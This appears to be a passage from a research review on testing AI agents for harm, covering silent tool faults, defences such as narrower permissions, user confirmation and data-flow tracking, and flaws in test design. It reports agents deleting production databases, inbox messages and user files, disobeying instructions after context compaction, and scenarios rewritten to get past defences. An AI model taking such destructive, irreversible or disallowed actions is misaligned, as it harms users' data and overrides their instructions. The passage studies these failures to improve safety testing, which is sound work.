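Faults that produce no error message are a more worrying source of harm than those that do, and agents handle them worse. In Kraishan's tests, agents treated a result as a problem in 91% of trials when the tool returned an error, but in 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They reported problems in 27% of trials with no injected fault, so the 59% overstates how often they noticed the wrong value. Telling them in the prompt to check each result made no difference. *AgentCheck* (2026), which alters tool responses in twelve ways, found a similar gap. Agents passed 86% to 100% of its tests when tools failed, depending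 on the fault, and 42% to 52% when tools returned bad data.

Messages between agents can also fail without an obvious error. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes thousands of runs in which messages were deliberately dropped, delayed, duplicated or damaged. About 21% of the resulting task failures gave no immediate signal, rising to 76% when part of a message was missing. If the missing part is "issue no refunds", the receiving agent can still read the message but doesn't learn that refunds are forbidden. The shop's wrong address is also hard to notice, because the tests run normally.

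### Which fixes worked

A setup fix and a model fix need different tests. A setup fix, such as a separate test database, should prevent the harm whichever model is running, so the scripted reckless agent is the right agent to test it with. To test a model fix, such as training a model to check which database it is using, the tester has to leave the fault in place.

The matched control also tests whether fixing the setup prevents harm. When Wang and colleagues removed the hazard, harm fell from 18–33% of sessions, depending on the model, to at most 1%. They also tested other defences taken from the incident reports or vendors' responses. The figures below combine all five models, except those for finished tasks, which cover only GPT-5.6-luna.

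| Defence | Sessions with harm | Harm after rewriting the scenario to get past the defence | Finished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% to 33%, depending on the model | | 94 of 234 (40%) |
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) | Not reported |
| Narrower permissions, spending caps and similar checks | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) | 57 of 120 (48%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested | 7 of 27 (26%) |
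| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) | 18 of 27 (67%) |

Confirmation prevented all the harm but seems to have kept GPT-5.6-luna from finishing many tasks, perhaps because the model waited for an answer or the user refused a necessary step. The other four models finished 75% of tasks with confirmation and 58% without any defence. The rows cover different scenarios, so these differences are only a rough guide to how confirmation affects task completion.

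The simulated user was also unusually reliable, approving only what the task called for. Real users approve requests without much scrutiny, and their review contributed to more than a third of the file-access reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. Asking for confirmation might not have protected the shop either, because the developer would probably have said yes to "May I run the tests?"

Data-flow tracking did well, but the scenarios run with defenses mix attacks with accidents. Tracking stops an agent from acting on an outsider's text or sending private data to the wrong place. It would probably do nothing about a wrong address in the shop's own settings. Narrower permissions suit that fault better. If the tests' database account can't erase live tables, the wrong address only causes an error message.

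Wang and colleagues also tested warnings, using 7 to 11 scenarios per model in which that model had usually done harm.

| Change | Sessions with harm, by model |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| Neutral note after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
| Note stating the fact, without its consequence | 58% to 82% |
| The rule repeated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| A safe way to do the job exists | 67% to 100% |
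| The task names the safe way | 17% to 60% |
| Note stating the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at most 62% for the others |

In the Replit rebuild, the last note was a warning that the tests drop the production database. It helped every model, but harm still reached 62%, so it can't replace a barrier. Someone also has to know about the hazard to write the warning, and an operator who knows the address is wrong can correct it. Warnings are more useful for hazards that have to stay, such as a live database the agent needs for its job.

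A warning is a change to the setup, although it works by influencing the model. The same tests suggest how much models could improve. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions, the agent had already read a tool output that showed the hazard, but the agent did not name the hazard in its own text before acting in any of the 164. Better models could have avoided some of the harm in those 64 sessions. In the other 100, the agent would have had to look for the hazard first, so a setup fix or a warning is a more reliable remedy.

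Lost instructions also need both kinds of fix. In the *Lost in Context Compaction* test, repeating the instruction after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13 out of 100. In those 13, the model disobeyed an instruction that was in the latest message. The same paper also describes a harness fix that stores such instructions separately and adds them back to every summary. This fix preserved over 90% of the instructions, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary compaction. Models then chose the compliant answer 93% to 96% of the time, but the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions, which are easier than leaving an inbox untouched.

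### How tests mislead

A test built from an incomplete incident report can be too easy to pass. In 51 rebuilds, the five models Wang and colleagues tested at first did no harm. Eleven of these rebuilds lacked some detail of the product, such as whether its interface loads images automatically, and eight of the 11 reproduced the harm once the researchers supplied the detail. Three other rebuilds needed only more turns to reproduce it, so a clean result may mean that the test stopped too early. GPT-5.6-luna deleted nothing in 30 repeats of the researchers' inbox rebuild, although gpt-oss-120b did delete messages in the separate inbox experiment. Either the model or the details could explain the difference.

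**Unnatural tasks.** A sentence about scoring or deadlines can push an agent to take a shortcut it otherwise wouldn't. Wang and colleagues found such sentences in four rebuilds whose source reports had none. Removing them barely changed the rate of harm in this case, from 27 of 59 sessions to 27 of 57. Their automatic check missed 14 of the 80 such sentences they planted on purpose, so a person should still read the prompt.

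A model may also recognise a famous incident used in a test from its training data. Three models could name the right incident from the opening of only 12 of the 108 rebuilt incidents, and harm occurred about as often in those 12 as in the rest.

In some of the seven rebuilds that lacked a proper matched control, the control removed both the hazard and the path to the harm. Suppose the shop's control has the right database address and also a test suite that no longer empties the customer table. This control will never lose a record, but nobody can tell which change prevented the loss. A harm check can also be too broad. In two rebuilds, a malicious mail server copied every message, so any email counted as harm, however careful the agent was.

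When Wang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 rebuilds, and a setup error excluded 15 more. The model's 12% harm rate covers only the remaining 63. Counting the empty replies as safe would have lowered that rate without evidence that the model had acted safely.

Most of these tests use a simple agent loop written by researchers, but customers use a product with its own instructions, tools and approval rules. Wang and colleagues therefore ran ten of their destructive scenarios in Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-sol and in Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, all in the same scenario. The user's files were iCloud placeholders, which look like documents but hold no content until the computer downloads it. The agents copied the empty placeholders and then deleted the originals.

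In the researchers' own loop, the same models caused harm in 3 and 4 of 30 sessions, so the loop seems to have been a fair substitute for the products overall. But each scenario had only three sessions per product, and harm in 0 of 3 sessions is compatible with a true rate as high as 56%. The products also ran unattended with approval prompts switched off, so the results are weak evidence about what happens when customers leave the prompts on. To find that out, a vendor would have to test the product with its default settings.
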